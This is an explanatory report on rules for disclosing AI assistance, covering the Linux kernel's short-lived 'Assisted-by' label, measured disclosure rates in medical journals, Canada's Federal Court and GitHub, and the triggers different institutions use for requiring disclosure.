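Several developers thought it mattered little whether the label named the model or just said "LLM". One had suggested adding a comment to the label, such as "translate commit message", "generate some test cases" or "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Jori Koolstra, who had started the argument by following the policy and naming a model in some clean-up patches, supported such comments, as did the maintainer Lorenzo Stoakes (2026).

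Konstantin Ryabitsev, who works on the kernel's infrastructure, had already tried a more uniform version in a commit to b4, a tool for handling emailed patches. The commit had the line "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]", where "codegen" means that the model wrote code. Another contributor might write "[triage, tests]" after using a model to sort bug reports and write tests. Ryabitsev said it was easy to teach a coding agent to add these words by putting an instruction in the file that agents read before starting work. He did not ask for them to be included in Corbet's patch, and they were never added to the documentation.

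This was probably the best proposal for reviewers. They need to check a patch differently if a model wrote its tests than if a model designed it, because a model that misunderstood the task may write tests that pass for the wrong reason. Fixed words in brackets would also be easier to count than free comments. But contributors would have to agree on what the words cover. If a programmer asks a model for three possible designs, rejects them all and writes a fourth, careful people would disagree about whether to list "design". And agents that fill in the words themselves have access only to their own session, so they would leave out a design the programmer worked out with another chatbot the day before.

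### One patch before and after

With the sign-off where Dunlap wanted it, Shulyupin's message would look roughly like this under the original rule:

```
docs: Remove stale ISDN parameters

Delete two entries for drivers that the kernel no longer has.

Assisted-by: Claude:claude-opus-4-6
Signed-off-by: Costa Shulyupin <email address>
```

After the July change, the same patch would end like this:

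```
Assisted-by: LLM
Signed-off-by: Costa Shulyupin <email address>
```

After October, only the sign-off would remain. The table compares the versions and adds Ryabitsev's format, assuming that Claude had found the outdated entries.

| Version | Line about AI | What a search of the Git history can find |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule, early 2026 | Assisted-by: Claude:claude-opus-4-6 | Commits labelled with that model |
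| July 2026 change | Assisted-by: LLM | Commits labelled as AI-assisted |
| Ryabitsev's format, never adopted | Assisted-by: LLM [triage] | Commits labelled with that kind of help |
| After October 2026 | None | Nothing, unless the author mentioned AI anyway |

Changing the documentation does not change old commits, so Shulyupin's label still includes the model's name if the maintainer who applied the patch left it in. Later commits labelled "LLM" do not record which company's model was involved or which version, and nobody can add this afterwards without rewriting the shared history. An investigator who suspects one faulty model release can no longer narrow the search to its commits. Where a maintainer removed the label, the original email may still have it, but a search of the commit history would miss it.

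None of the versions recorded the prompts, the model's rejected suggestions or which lines it wrote. Ryabitsev's format would have partly answered Dunlap's question, but even with the original label, someone investigating a security flaw would have had to write to Shulyupin, who might not have remembered the details.

### Why the kernel dropped the label

The plain label was in use for less than three months. In early September, Torvalds joked that AI was easy to blame for the unusual size of an early test version of Linux 7.3. Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, pointed out that the kernel already had a label that could settle the question. But the label could settle it only if people had used it consistently. Otherwise, more labels in a release might mean more AI use, or just that more contributors had read the rule.

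Corbet reported on the Linux news site LWN that developers had made a record 18,533 changes up to the seventh test version of Linux 7.3, and that 1,884 of them, about 10%, had an "Assisted-by" line. At the Maintainers Summit in Prague on 8 October, the graphics maintainer Dave Airlie guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now used language models, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). The two figures are not directly comparable, because Airlie's is a share of people and Corbet's is a share of changes, but nobody at the meeting seems to have thought the labels were close to complete. Some contributors had never read the rule, others kept quiet because they feared a backlash, and few maintainers asked about it.

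Corbet told the meeting to enforce the labelling requirement or drop it. Torvalds worried that a compulsory label would scare people away from useful tools, and thought many were ashamed to admit using them. Shuah Khan still found the label helpful. Thomas Gleixner half-joked that the project needed a "Not-assisted-by" label instead, and Arnd Bergmann said one would help him decide whom to spend time helping. If nearly everyone uses AI, a label for unassisted work would be more informative, but people would be tempted to add it falsely if it got them extra attention.

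The meeting agreed to drop the label, and Levin, who had drafted the original policy, posted a patch to remove it the next day. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Kroah-Hartman, the label's strongest defender in July, now supported removing it. The patch was still waiting to be merged in mid-October. The current Linux kernel documentation no longer has the section on attribution. Its instructions for AI assistants that fix bugs used to tell them to leave out "Signed-off-by" and add "Assisted-by", but now tell them only to leave out "Signed-off-by".

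Pinchart argued on the mailing list that the project still needed clear expectations about AI, even if some people ignored them. Torvalds replied sarcastically that, by that logic, the kernel should forbid compilers so that developers had to prove their understanding by writing processor instructions by hand. He expects contributors to understand what they submit, whatever tools they use. In July, as Willison (2026) quotes him, he had already said that "Linux is not one of those anti-AI projects" and invited anyone who objected to start their own version.

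The comparison with compilers is an argument against a ban, but Pinchart wanted disclosure. It also overlooks that reviewers have to read the code a language model writes, whereas they can normally read a programmer's source code and ignore the compiler's output. Torvalds had made a better argument in January, when Stoakes wanted stronger wording against low-quality AI patches. He answered that documentation would not help, because the people who send such patches do not label them.

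Torvalds gave an example of useful disclosure in the same week. He sent ten patches to relieve a slowdown that occurs when many processors read the same file. According to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), he said that Anthropic's Claude Code had written the implementation, tests and first documentation and reviewed the code under his direction, while he ran the benchmarks himself. Reviewers then found a race condition, a bug that appears only when operations overlap in time. They could see from his description who had done what, but would have learned little from "Assisted-by: LLM".

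The kernel's review process now also uses AI, which makes it harder to decide which patches a label should cover. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) describes a bot called Sashiko that reviews patches, and a project that runs several models on each patch and also uses them to create and edit commit messages. In July, Koolstra had asked whether the label should cover Sashiko too. If so, a programmer who wrote every line by hand might still need one, but excluding Sashiko would leave a model's help in finding and fixing a bug unrecorded.

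The project gave up the searchable label, but maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. The suggestion at the summit was to put this in the cover letter. The separate guidelines on tool-generated content also remain, with their exemptions for spelling fixes and similar changes. A single patch like Shulyupin's usually has no cover letter, so the natural place for the explanation is below the dashes. A useful note there might read: "Claude searched for parameters without a matching driver and found these two. I checked both against the source code." This answers Dunlap's question. The contributor should keep the model's version in a private file, since kernel contributors are no longer asked to report it.

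Outside the project, LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) criticises the change, predicting that when serious defects appear, nobody will readily be able to tell whether a model introduced them. That is a fair complaint, but only a tenth of changes were labelled, so developers could not readily tell before October either. The post also argues that because US copyright covers only human work, companies could ignore the kernel's licence and keep their versions private if nobody can tell which parts people wrote. But the label applied to a whole commit, so it would have shown a court only that a model had some part in the change, not which lines it wrote.

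### Projects with other rules

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, had chosen a similar arrangement by June 2026. Pinchart told the kernel list that its contributors must disclose AI help but may not list an AI tool as a co-author or add "Assisted-by" lines to their commits. Reviewers get the information when deciding whether to accept the change, and the permanent history stays free of product names. The record then depends on the site that hosts the discussion, so a project that changes hosts has to move its discussions to keep the record.

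Other projects have refused or restricted AI-generated code. The council of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024 because of copyright risk, poor quality and ethical concerns. NetBSD, a separate operating system, classes code from language models as "tainted" and requires written approval from its core developers before anyone adds it. It's FOSS described both rules in a comparison published around the time of the kernel's first policy.

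In June 2025 QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware in software, announced that it would decline contributions its maintainers believed to contain AI-generated code. Contributors to QEMU use the Developer Certificate of Origin to certify that they have the right to submit their code. Because the law on the copyright and licensing of model output was unsettled, QEMU's developers did not see how a contributor could credibly certify this for AI-generated code. The Linux kernel uses the same certificate but accepts AI-generated code, leaving that judgment and the risk to the person who signs.

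Where a project forbids AI-generated code, contributors who submit a patch imply that it contains none, as lawyers do when they file a brief without a notice in the Dallas federal court. In the kernel today, a missing label doesn't indicate whether AI was used. NetBSD's approvals could make a better record than either, because they would show who accepted which generated code, and when. But a busy project could hardly approve every patch this way, and there is no record when a contributor uses AI without asking. A NetBSD or QEMU maintainer who suspects this has the problem Babka described of having a strong impression but no proof.

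## How often required disclosures are made

A software maintainer who suspects a contributor of hiding AI use can rarely prove it. Estimating how many people in a large group fail to disclose it is easier, and several teams have tried to do so for scientific papers. They start from the disclosure rate, the share of works that include a statement of AI use. A text search is often enough to measure this rate, but a low rate can mean either that people ignore the rule or that few of them used AI in ways the rule covers.

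A hypothetical journal publishes 1,000 papers. Authors used AI in 400 of them, but in 150 it only checked the grammar, which the journal exempts, so 250 papers needed a statement. Fifty papers have one, but ten of those disclose only a grammar check. The disclosure rate is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. The rule should be judged by the compliance rate, which is 40 out of 250, or 16%. Calculating that rate requires evidence of AI use in the same papers that doesn't depend on the authors' own statements, and the count must apply the disclosure requirement those authors faced. Each published count fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

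### The ratio of 40 to 1

The largest study is *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, by He and Bu (2025) of Peking University. It covers the AI policies of 5,114 journals that rank in the top quarter of their fields, and 5.2 million papers those journals published between January 2021 and June 2025. In January 2025, 3,556 of the journals required disclosure, 1,529 had no policy on authors' use of AI, 27 banned it and 2 allowed it without disclosure. By October nearly 800 more required disclosure.

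He and Bu estimated how much AI text the papers contained by counting adjectives in their abstracts. Language models use some words, such as "pivotal" and "intricate", more than people do. If an adjective has frequency *h* in human writing and *m* in AI writing, its expected frequency in a mixture is (1 − α)*h* + α*m*, where α is the proportion of AI text. The method finds the α that best fits all the adjectives in a large group of abstracts. For example, if an adjective appears once per 1,000 human abstracts, 21 times per 1,000 AI abstracts and 5 times per 1,000 journal abstracts, the estimate of α from that word alone is 20%.

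Three other methods produced similar trends: counting 110 telltale words, comparing word frequencies with those from before ChatGPT, and running the commercial detector ZeroGPT. The first two agreed closely with the main estimate, but they also count words, so they would share many of its errors. ZeroGPT works differently and agreed less well, and it was run on only 30 abstracts a month.

The estimated proportion of AI text grew at about the same pace in journals with and without an AI policy, and He and Bu conclude that the policies have failed to restrain AI use. That is a weak argument against disclosure rules, which don't ask anyone to use less AI. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal adopted its policy, so some journals counted as having a policy may have had none for most of the period.

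He and Bu searched the full text of 164,579 papers for words that might belong to a disclosure, and a language model then judged whether each passage described the authors' own use of AI for writing. Of the 75,172 papers published since the start of 2023, only 76, about 0.1%, had such a statement. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025, when the estimated proportion of AI text (α) was about 17%, or about 40 times as high.

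About two-thirds of the 76 papers came from journals with an AI policy. About 70% of all the journals had one, so this is roughly the share to expect if the policies made no difference. However, the full texts came mostly from open-access journals and may not be representative of all the journals.

Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reported the ratio as one disclosure of AI use for every 40 suspected papers. He and Bu describe it in similar terms, but their method can't identify individual papers. The 17% estimate is a share of the text across all the abstracts, while the 0.43% is a share of papers. The 17% could arise if a sixth of authors had a model write the whole abstract, or if every author had a model write a sixth of it. There would be about 40 papers with AI text for every disclosure in the first case, and more than 200 in the second.

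Other problems make the ratio too high. Some rules exempt light polishing, which He and Bu acknowledge they can't distinguish from drafting. If half of the AI text came from exempt polishing, the ratio would fall to 20 to 1. Leaving out the journals without a policy would change little, because about a third of the disclosures came from them too.

The search may also have missed statements. He and Bu report the 76 as disclosures in the Methods or acknowledgments, whereas Elsevier asks for a separate declaration. The sample contains only 4,513 full texts from 2025, so a rate of 0.43% is about 19 papers, and finding another 19 would halve the ratio. The ratio of 40 is therefore uncertain, but it would take several large errors in the same direction to eliminate the gap. Most authors whose papers contain AI text evidently disclose nothing.

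### Checking the same papers twice

Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, looked for AI text and disclosures in the same articles. They ran 7,251 articles that *JAMA Network Open* published between January 2022 and March 2025 through the detector Originality.AI, which estimates the probability that more than 10% of a text is AI-generated. It flagged 195 articles, and the share flagged rose from zero in the first month to about 11% in the last. The team then searched the acknowledgments for the names of language models and kept only the statements about writing.

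Fifteen articles disclosed help with the writing. The detector flagged 195 articles, and six of them (3.1%) had such a disclosure.

Before ChatGPT became popular, Originality.AI flagged between 0% and 2.2% of the articles in the study each month, presumably by mistake. At an error rate of 1%, about 73 of the 195 flags would be wrong, and the six disclosures would still be only 5% of the remaining 122. The detector also missed nine of the fifteen papers whose authors disclosed using AI, perhaps because they had used it only lightly, so there were probably more undisclosed cases than flags.

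Some of the flagged articles broke no rule. JAMA Network began requiring disclosure in August 2023, about halfway through the period, and the detector can't show whether a flagged author used AI in a way that required disclosure. This is still the best test of the three steps together (finding the AI use, finding the disclosure statement and matching them), and a journal could repeat it on its own archive in a few days.

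The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) used a more reliable detector on submissions to its ten journals. Evanko and Di Natale report in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* that it flagged only 0.22% of 18,467 abstracts from before ChatGPT. In 2024 it flagged 23% of abstracts but only 10% of methods sections, so estimates of how many authors used AI depend heavily on the part of the paper tested. Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, quotes a *Nature* report that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed using AI to prepare their manuscripts, although the publisher requires disclosure.

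### Asking every author

Authors who have to add a statement to a paper may forget, so two groups of medical journals have tried asking about AI on the submission form. *JAMA* published the results in two research letters in January 2026.

A letter by Perlis and colleagues covers more than 105,000 manuscripts submitted to 13 JAMA Network journals between August 2023 and October 2025. Authors disclosed AI use in 3.3% of them, and the rate rose from 1.7% at the start to 6.0% at the end, according to Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), a blog's copy of a MedPage Today report. About two-thirds of the disclosed uses were correcting or refining language, and 5.5% were drafting. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, an earlier count of the same journals by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, found 2,257 disclosures among 82,829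 manuscripts (2.7%) up to May 2025. Rates ranged from 1.6% at *JAMA Dermatology* to 4.1% at *JAMA Network Open*.

The second letter, *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, covers 25,114 research manuscripts that 49 BMJ Group journals received between April and November 2024, just after BMJ made its questions about AI compulsory. Authors disclosed AI use in 1,431 of them, or 5.7%. The monthly rate rose from 4.5% in April to 7.3% in October. Of those who disclosed, 87% had used AI to improve their writing. Although the questions were compulsory, 31% of those who disclosed didn't name the tool, which someone would need to know to trace a faulty model.

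Both teams think authors underreported. EASE's *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (2026), a notice from the European Association of Science Editors, compares the 5.7% with earlier estimates of 28% to 76%. That comparison exaggerates the problem, because surveys of researchers cover any use of AI in their work, while the form covers one manuscript. The detector results are better evidence. AACR's journals are also medical, and nearly a quarter of their 2024 abstracts contained AI text. Even if half of those authors had done nothing BMJ would want disclosed, more than 11% would have had something to disclose, about twice the BMJ rate.

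Perlis told MedPage Today that journals have to trust authors to be honest about AI, as they do about other disclosures. He also thinks asking about AI use is useful whatever the answer, because it makes authors consider that they are responsible for the whole article.

### Four declarations in a year

Canada's Federal Court gets far fewer disclosures than the medical journals. Since December 2023 it has required a declaration of AI-generated content, which can be a single sentence, like the court's sample in Pharma in Brief's *Federal Court notice on use of artificial intelligence in court proceedings* (2024). Paul Crampton, then the chief justice, said in CBA National's *‘If you're going to be using AI, we want to know’* that "only three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 had a declaration.

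Roughly one in every 7,000 to 9,300 filings included a declaration, or between 0.011% and 0.014%. The 28,000 filings seem to be cases, because the court received more than 24,000 immigration filings that year and its judges use similar numbers when they talk about new cases. Each case usually involves several documents, so the rate per document is probably lower.

Nobody knows how many of those cases included AI-generated content, but compliance would be very low even if few did. If the share were only 1%, about 280 cases would have needed a declaration, and the four made would be a compliance rate of 1.4%. At 10%, the rate would be 0.14%. Crampton noted that more than half the people in a room typically raise their hands when someone asks who uses AI. A show of hands at a conference includes people who use AI for tasks such as summarising an email, so it doesn't measure how many lawyers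 should have made a declaration. But it makes Crampton's most charitable explanation, that people weren't using AI on their submissions, hard to believe.

Canada's Federal Court tried several ways to increase the number of AI declarations. In May 2024 it promised not to draw negative conclusions from a declaration. On 1 November, having received only two declarations in ten months, it posted YouTube videos in which judges explained the rule (Schmitz, 2024, *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure*). By the end of May 2025, the total was four or five at the last check, according to the Canadian Bar Association's *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025).

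In June 2025 a Federal Court associate judge ordered an immigration lawyer to pay $100 personally for failing to disclose AI use, which came to light because two of the cited cases didn't exist. Chief Justice Crampton said the court wouldn't hesitate to order larger sums or start contempt proceedings, but in October there were still very few declarations (interview in Schmitz (2025), *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers*). The fine was small and there is little chance of getting caught by anything but a fake citation, so a lawyer who checks the citations risks almost nothing by not disclosing.

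### Why a search for AI labels can't give a rate

Disclosure seems easiest to measure in software projects, because anyone can search their history. The kernel's figure of about 10% is a true disclosure rate, since it counts every change in the period, labelled or not. A widely quoted figure for GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, measures something different.

In *The AI Attribution Paradox*, Kraishan (2025) analysed 14,300 commits from 7,393 GitHub projects between 2023 and 2025. AI had contributed to 95.2% of them, but only 29.5% credited it explicitly; the others mentioned a tool without saying that it had helped to write the code. Programmers who mentioned Claude gave explicit credit 80.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for GitHub Copilot. Explicit credit rose from almost none in early 2024 to 40% by late 2025.

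Kraishan found the commits by searching their messages for the names of AI tools and for phrases such as "ai generated", so commits whose authors used AI without mentioning it could hardly get into the sample. The sample therefore can't establish a disclosure rate of 29.5% or show that nearly all code is now written with AI. The 95.2% figure mostly measures how well the search terms worked.

If programmers used AI on 10,000 commits, mentioned it in 1,000 and explicitly credited it in 295, the search would find only the 1,000 and give a rate of 29.5%, although the real rate would be just under 3%. The search would give the same 29.5% if they had used AI on 100,000 commits and mentioned it in the same 1,000. GitHub's limit of 1,000 results per search also affects the overall figure. It cut off results for common terms such as "copilot" but not rarer ones, so the mix of tools in the sample differs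 from the mix in use.

The study is more useful for showing how programmers who mention AI word their credit and how others respond. To estimate how often programmers disclose AI use, Kraishan would have needed a random sample of all commits and an independent sign of whether AI was used in each. Such a sign is much harder to obtain for code than for prose.

### Why people stay silent

One of Crampton's explanations was that some people don't know the rule. The editors interviewed for *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure*, a study of journals in health professions education, suspected the same of their authors. One editor's policy suggested putting the disclosure in the Methods, but that editor had only seen it at the end, among the acknowledgments. Ignorance of the rule can't explain the JAMA and BMJ figures, though, because everyone who submits a manuscript there sees the question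 about AI use.

Authors who know the rule may not know whether it applies to them. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, points out that many journals want authors to disclose AI that helped to "create, review, revise, or edit" a manuscript, but not AI that checked grammar and spelling. A chatbot asked to correct the grammar may also revise the text. Perlis's team, replying to a reader's letter about their findings, also thought that authors may disagree about which uses they should disclose (*Author AI Disclosure in JAMA*). The slides for a talk Perlis gave in April 2026 include an invented pie chart, meant as a joke, that divides authors into those who disclosed AI use, those asking "What is AI?" and those "prevaricating" (Duke Clinical Research Institute, 2026).

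Glynn, a critic of He and Bu's conclusions, told Bradford in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* that publishers should drop exemptions for "light editing" because nobody can say where it ends. Dropping them would make the rule clearer but would also fill the records with disclosures of grammar checks.

In a video explaining when the Federal Court of Canada requires an AI declaration, Justice Alan Diner tells lawyers to ask themselves whether AI is doing something they would previously have done themselves or given to a junior colleague. Using a grammar checker or legal research software doesn't require a declaration, but asking a chatbot for the leading cases does, even if the lawyer then reads every one. The test is sensible for a chatbot in a browser window but less helpful for legal research software that contains a chatbot, which fits both categories. Months after the video,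 a representative of intellectual property lawyers was still asking the court when a declaration was necessary.

The third reason is fear that readers will think less of the work. Matsubara suggests that authors may worry that reviewers will score a polished manuscript lower if it comes with an AI disclosure, because journals rarely explain how they take disclosures into account. Experiments partly support this fear, including the one in which American laypeople expected worse work from a language model than from a doctoral student. He and Bu cite Schilke and Reimann, who found that disclosing AI use erodes trust, and Reif, Larrick and Soll, who found that people who use AI face a social penalty for it.

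The evidence from real decisions is more mixed. Manuscripts submitted to JAMA Network were more likely to include an AI disclosure if editors rejected them, or if the authors withdrew them before review, than if editors accepted them or asked for revisions. This is consistent with a penalty for disclosure, but weaker papers may also contain more AI text. The AACR data point towards the second explanation. At AACR, editors also rejected manuscripts with AI text before peer review at a much higher rate, and they can't have been reacting to the detector's scores, because Evanko and Di Natale ran it on past submissions. The editors may have noticed the style, but most of them had no disclosure to react to.

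Programmers seem to face only a small penalty for disclosing AI use. Kraishan found that commits that explicitly credited AI drew 23% more questions and 21% more comments than other commits in the sample, but the tone of the comments stayed neutral. The choice of tool mattered 20 to 30 times as much as the wording. Disclosure is arguably meant to prompt this closer scrutiny, but a busy contributor may see the extra questions as a burden. Programmers who expected a hostile reaction probably left AI out of their commit messages, so the study would have missed the projects where the penalty is worst.

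A promise of fair treatment may not be enough to overcome the fear of disclosing AI use. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* now tells authors that there should be no "penalty" for using AI (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors*), but it is too soon to see results. Canada's Federal Court made a similar promise in May 2024 and received almost no declarations. Perhaps few lawyers heard about the promise, or perhaps they believed the judge but worried that the opposing lawyer, who also reads the declaration, would use it against them. A journal can keep an author's answer from reviewers, but the court can't easily keep a declaration from the other side, because its purpose is to put them on notice.

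### The form of the question, the field and the date

The disclosure rates differ by a factor of several hundred even before the computing conferences come in.

| Works | Period | How people disclose | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings at the Federal Court of Canada | 2024 | Add a sentence to the document | About 0.01% |
| Published papers, He and Bu's sample | 2023 to early 2025 | Add a statement to the paper | 0.1% |
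| Published articles in *JAMA Network Open* | 2022 to March 2025 | Add a statement to the paper | 0.2% |
| Submissions to JAMA Network journals | August 2023 to October 2025 | Answer a compulsory question | 3.3% |
| Submissions to BMJ Group journals | April to November 2024 | Answer a compulsory question | 5.7% |
| Changes to the Linux kernel | Development of version 7.3, 2026 | Add a label to the commit | About 10% |

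Disclosure rates rise over time within a single setting. JAMA Network's rate, for example, more than tripled in 26 months. But the date explains little of the difference between settings. In October 2024, 7.3% of BMJ's submissions disclosed AI use, while the Federal Court of Canada had received two declarations since December 2023.

The form of the question seems to matter most at the lower end of the table. When a *JAMA Network Open* form asked authors whether they had used AI, they said yes for 4.1% of submissions. When Wolfrath's team searched the journal's published articles, it found a disclosure in 0.2%. Some of that gap comes from the counting, since about half of the published articles came out before the requirement existed and the team left out uses such as writing code. If all fifteen disclosures came from the later half, the rate would be about 0.4%, still only a tenth of the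 rate on the form. Journals also rejected more of the papers whose authors had disclosed AI use. But the gap is large enough to suggest that many disclosures made on the form never reached readers.

Disclosure statements that authors have to remember to include can still work reasonably well where a journal pushes for them. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* found statements in 51 of 2,046 articles (2.5%), about 25 times He and Bu's rate. Nearly half of them came from one journal, *BMC Medical Education*, and 12 of the 13 journals with any disclosures gave authors guidance on how to write them. Nine other journals had no disclosures.

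The field, or its customs, probably explains the highest disclosure rates. Two computing conferences reached 40% and 64%, compared with 6% at JAMA Network for papers from about the same time. Computer scientists may use AI more, and they have less reason to be embarrassed about it. The conferences' rules also differ from the medical journals' in wording and in where the statement goes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the field. Kernel developers customarily label everything, which may be why a label that many contributors resented still reached 10%.

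A journal could separate these effects by randomly showing half its authors one version of the question and half another in the same month. One version could ask "Did you use AI?" and the other could list tasks, such as drafting, translation and data analysis, with a box for each. If the list produced three times as many disclosures, the form would be the cause, because field and date would be the same for both groups. Anyone can run a simpler test by comparing papers in the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* from before and after it made the AI statement compulsory. That comparison would also pick up the general rise in AI use, but the rise would be unlikely to explain a jump within a few months.

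If a journal requires authors to say whether they used AI, an author who wants to hide it must sign a false statement rather than just leave out the disclosure. Authors can still lie, but the journal then has a dated denial that an investigator can later check against the author's drafts.

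## Choosing the trigger and the detail to ask for

An institution that asks about AI on its submission form has to decide which uses people must disclose and how much detail to ask for. Most rules use one of four triggers: any use of AI, use that creates new content, substantive use, or use in tasks that the rule names.

Suppose a transport researcher is writing a paper on whether a new timetable made buses late, and uses AI four times. A grammar tool changes "Delays rose after the timetable changed" to "The timetable change increased delays". In a chat about the results, a model suggests that school holidays might explain some of the pattern, and the researcher tests the idea and writes it up unaided. The code editor completes most lines of the analysis script as the researcher types. Finally, an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step jobs by itself, runs overnight. It merges the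 data, drops records that look faulty, compares several statistical models and returns a table.

The table below shows how four texts apply to these cases: the 2026 rule of ICLR, a large machine learning conference; the authorship policy of ACM, a computing society; the July 2026 draft of the proposed international standard; and ICLR's 2027 rule.

| What happened | Any use (ICLR 2026) | New content (ACM) | Substantive use (draft standard) | Named tasks (ICLR 2027) |
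|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar tool rewrote a sentence | Disclose, if the tool runs on a language model | No need | Disclose, because the meaning changed | Recommended |
| Idea came from a chat | Disclose | Probably no need | Arguable | Required as a hypothesis, recommended as brainstorming |
| Editor completed the code line by line | Disclose | Disclose | Probably disclose, since small uses add up | Required as implementing a method, recommended as writing code |
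| Agent ran the analysis | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose | Required, task by task |

### Any use

For its 2026 conference, ICLR told authors that "Any use of an LLM must be disclosed", from grammar fixes to research ideas and experiment code. The rule is easy to state, and authors can't claim that a use was too small to mention. But a researcher has to report a reworded sentence as well as an agent that ran overnight, and readers learn to skim statements that are mostly about grammar. The rule also depends on authors noticing every use, which is hard when a tool completes code as they type.

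Even a rule this simple caused confusion. *ICLR 2026*, a post on the CSPaper forum, quotes another official text from the same conference, which asked for a description only if a model played a "significant role" in the ideas or the writing. An author who used a model only to correct some grammar would have had to disclose it under the first text but not the second.

ICLR (2026) explained afterwards that it had enforced its AI policies mainly by flagging reviews that two detectors both classified as entirely AI-generated and by searching submissions for references to publications that don't exist. At least three people looked at each paper with a flagged reference before the conference rejected it. Neither check would find the researcher's borrowed idea or polished sentence. An any-use rule therefore creates many duties that an institution can't check, although it removes an excuse when a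 use is discovered some other way.

### Use that creates new content

ACM requires authors to disclose their use of generative AI to create content. ACM's *Frequently Asked Questions* contrasts generating new content with improving the quality of a work, as a copy editor would. Researchers already draw this line for human help, which makes the trigger easy to explain.

Whether the line holds for AI is disputed. Hosseini et al. (2025), in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, accept that writing assistance could blur into text creation but argue that people can tell the two apart, because a model delivers what the user requests. The bus sentence is a counterexample, since the researcher wanted better grammar and got a causal claim that the data may not support. A rule-writer who chooses this trigger should make it depend on what the tool returned, as Elsevier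 does when it exempts spelling and grammar checks but not restructured sentences.

Ideas are a second gap. ACM's sample statement mentions text, tables, graphs, code, data and citations, so it doesn't cover the chatbot's school-holiday suggestion if the researcher wrote it up alone. ACL, the Association for Computational Linguistics, covers ideas by asking whether a human colleague who offered the same one would deserve co-authorship or an acknowledgment. That test is useful because researchers have practice with it. A colleague who suggested school holidays might or might not be thanked in the paper, and the researcher can apply the same standard to the chatbot.

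ACL also has a middle category for generated text about existing ideas. It asks authors to say where they used such text and to convince reviewers that they checked it. ACNS, a small academic publisher with much the same categories, exempts predictive keyboards and similar short completions. That exemption could reasonably cover a code editor finishing a variable name, but the case for extending it to a whole function is weak.

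### Substantive use

The draft standard by Weaver and colleagues would have authors disclose AI use that "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement" or otherwise substantively influences the research or its reporting. Authors decide by asking whether a peer in their field would reasonably need to know about the use to understand how they did the research or to judge its reliability. Spellchecking, grammar correction and polishing generally don't require disclosure if they leave the meaning unchanged.

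The drafters decided against a percentage because nobody has a clear way to calculate how much of a result AI influenced. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure in Research* (Seghers, Weaver and Perkins, 2026) cites a published statement disclosing that AI was used for "optimization of less than 10% of code" and for editing 25% of the manuscript. A reader can't tell from those figures whether the optimized code included the line that computed the main result.

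This trigger handles the accumulation of small uses better than the others because, under the draft, authors should consider the combined effect of repeated uses. Three hundred completed lines of code, each trivial alone, may amount to a script that the researcher never designed. The trigger also clearly covers AI agents, because decisions that an expert would normally make count when researchers delegate them to AI, "even if a human researcher later validated or verified the result". The version shown in Vancouver lacked those words.

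The drawback is that careful people reach different answers. Seghers and colleagues asked their audience whether a chemical engineer should disclose AI polishing, and then whether a philosopher should. Polishing resembles a spellcheck for the engineer, but it may alter the philosopher's claim, because a philosophical argument can depend on a single word. They also asked about ideas from a chat that the authors never used. These leave no trace in the paper but may have influenced the authors' thinking.

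The draft gives conflicting guidance on the school-holiday idea. The suggestion shaped the researcher's judgement, which is a reason to disclose it, but a reader can assess the test of the idea without knowing who proposed it. Because the draft advises authors to disclose when in doubt, a conscientious author will disclose more than a careless one who used AI in the same way.

### Named tasks

A rule that names tasks moves most of the judgement from authors to the rule-writer. The most widely backed list for writing comes from STM, an association of academic publishers. STM's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025) distinguishes nine activities:

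- refining, correcting or formatting text to make the language clearer;
- drafting text;
- translating the manuscript;
- making or editing images that are purely illustrative;
- refining or formatting reported data;
- making or editing charts of research results;
- refining or formatting code without changing what it does;
- finding references;
- presenting AI-generated content as though it were original research data.

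Each entry has examples and exclusions. A spelling checker belongs under refining, while a tool that significantly rewrites or expands a passage belongs under drafting. Formatting citations with BibTeX doesn't count as AI help with references. STM's earlier guidelines recommended no disclosure for the first activity and a ban on the last. For each activity, publishers decide whether to allow it, whether authors must tell editors and reviewers, and whether they must also tell readers. Separating the last two decisions helps because a reviewer may need information that would clutter the published article.

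STM deliberately left the rules to publishers and limited its list to manuscript preparation. Of the bus researcher's four cases, the list covers only the sentence. It excludes writing new analysis code and almost everything the agent did. Schoenenberger, McNeice and van Rossum (2025), in *Classifying AI Use in Manuscript Preparation*, expect to revise what they call a "living document". The draft standard is broader, with 18 categories from idea generation to editing, but it uses them to describe AI use that already meets its trigger.

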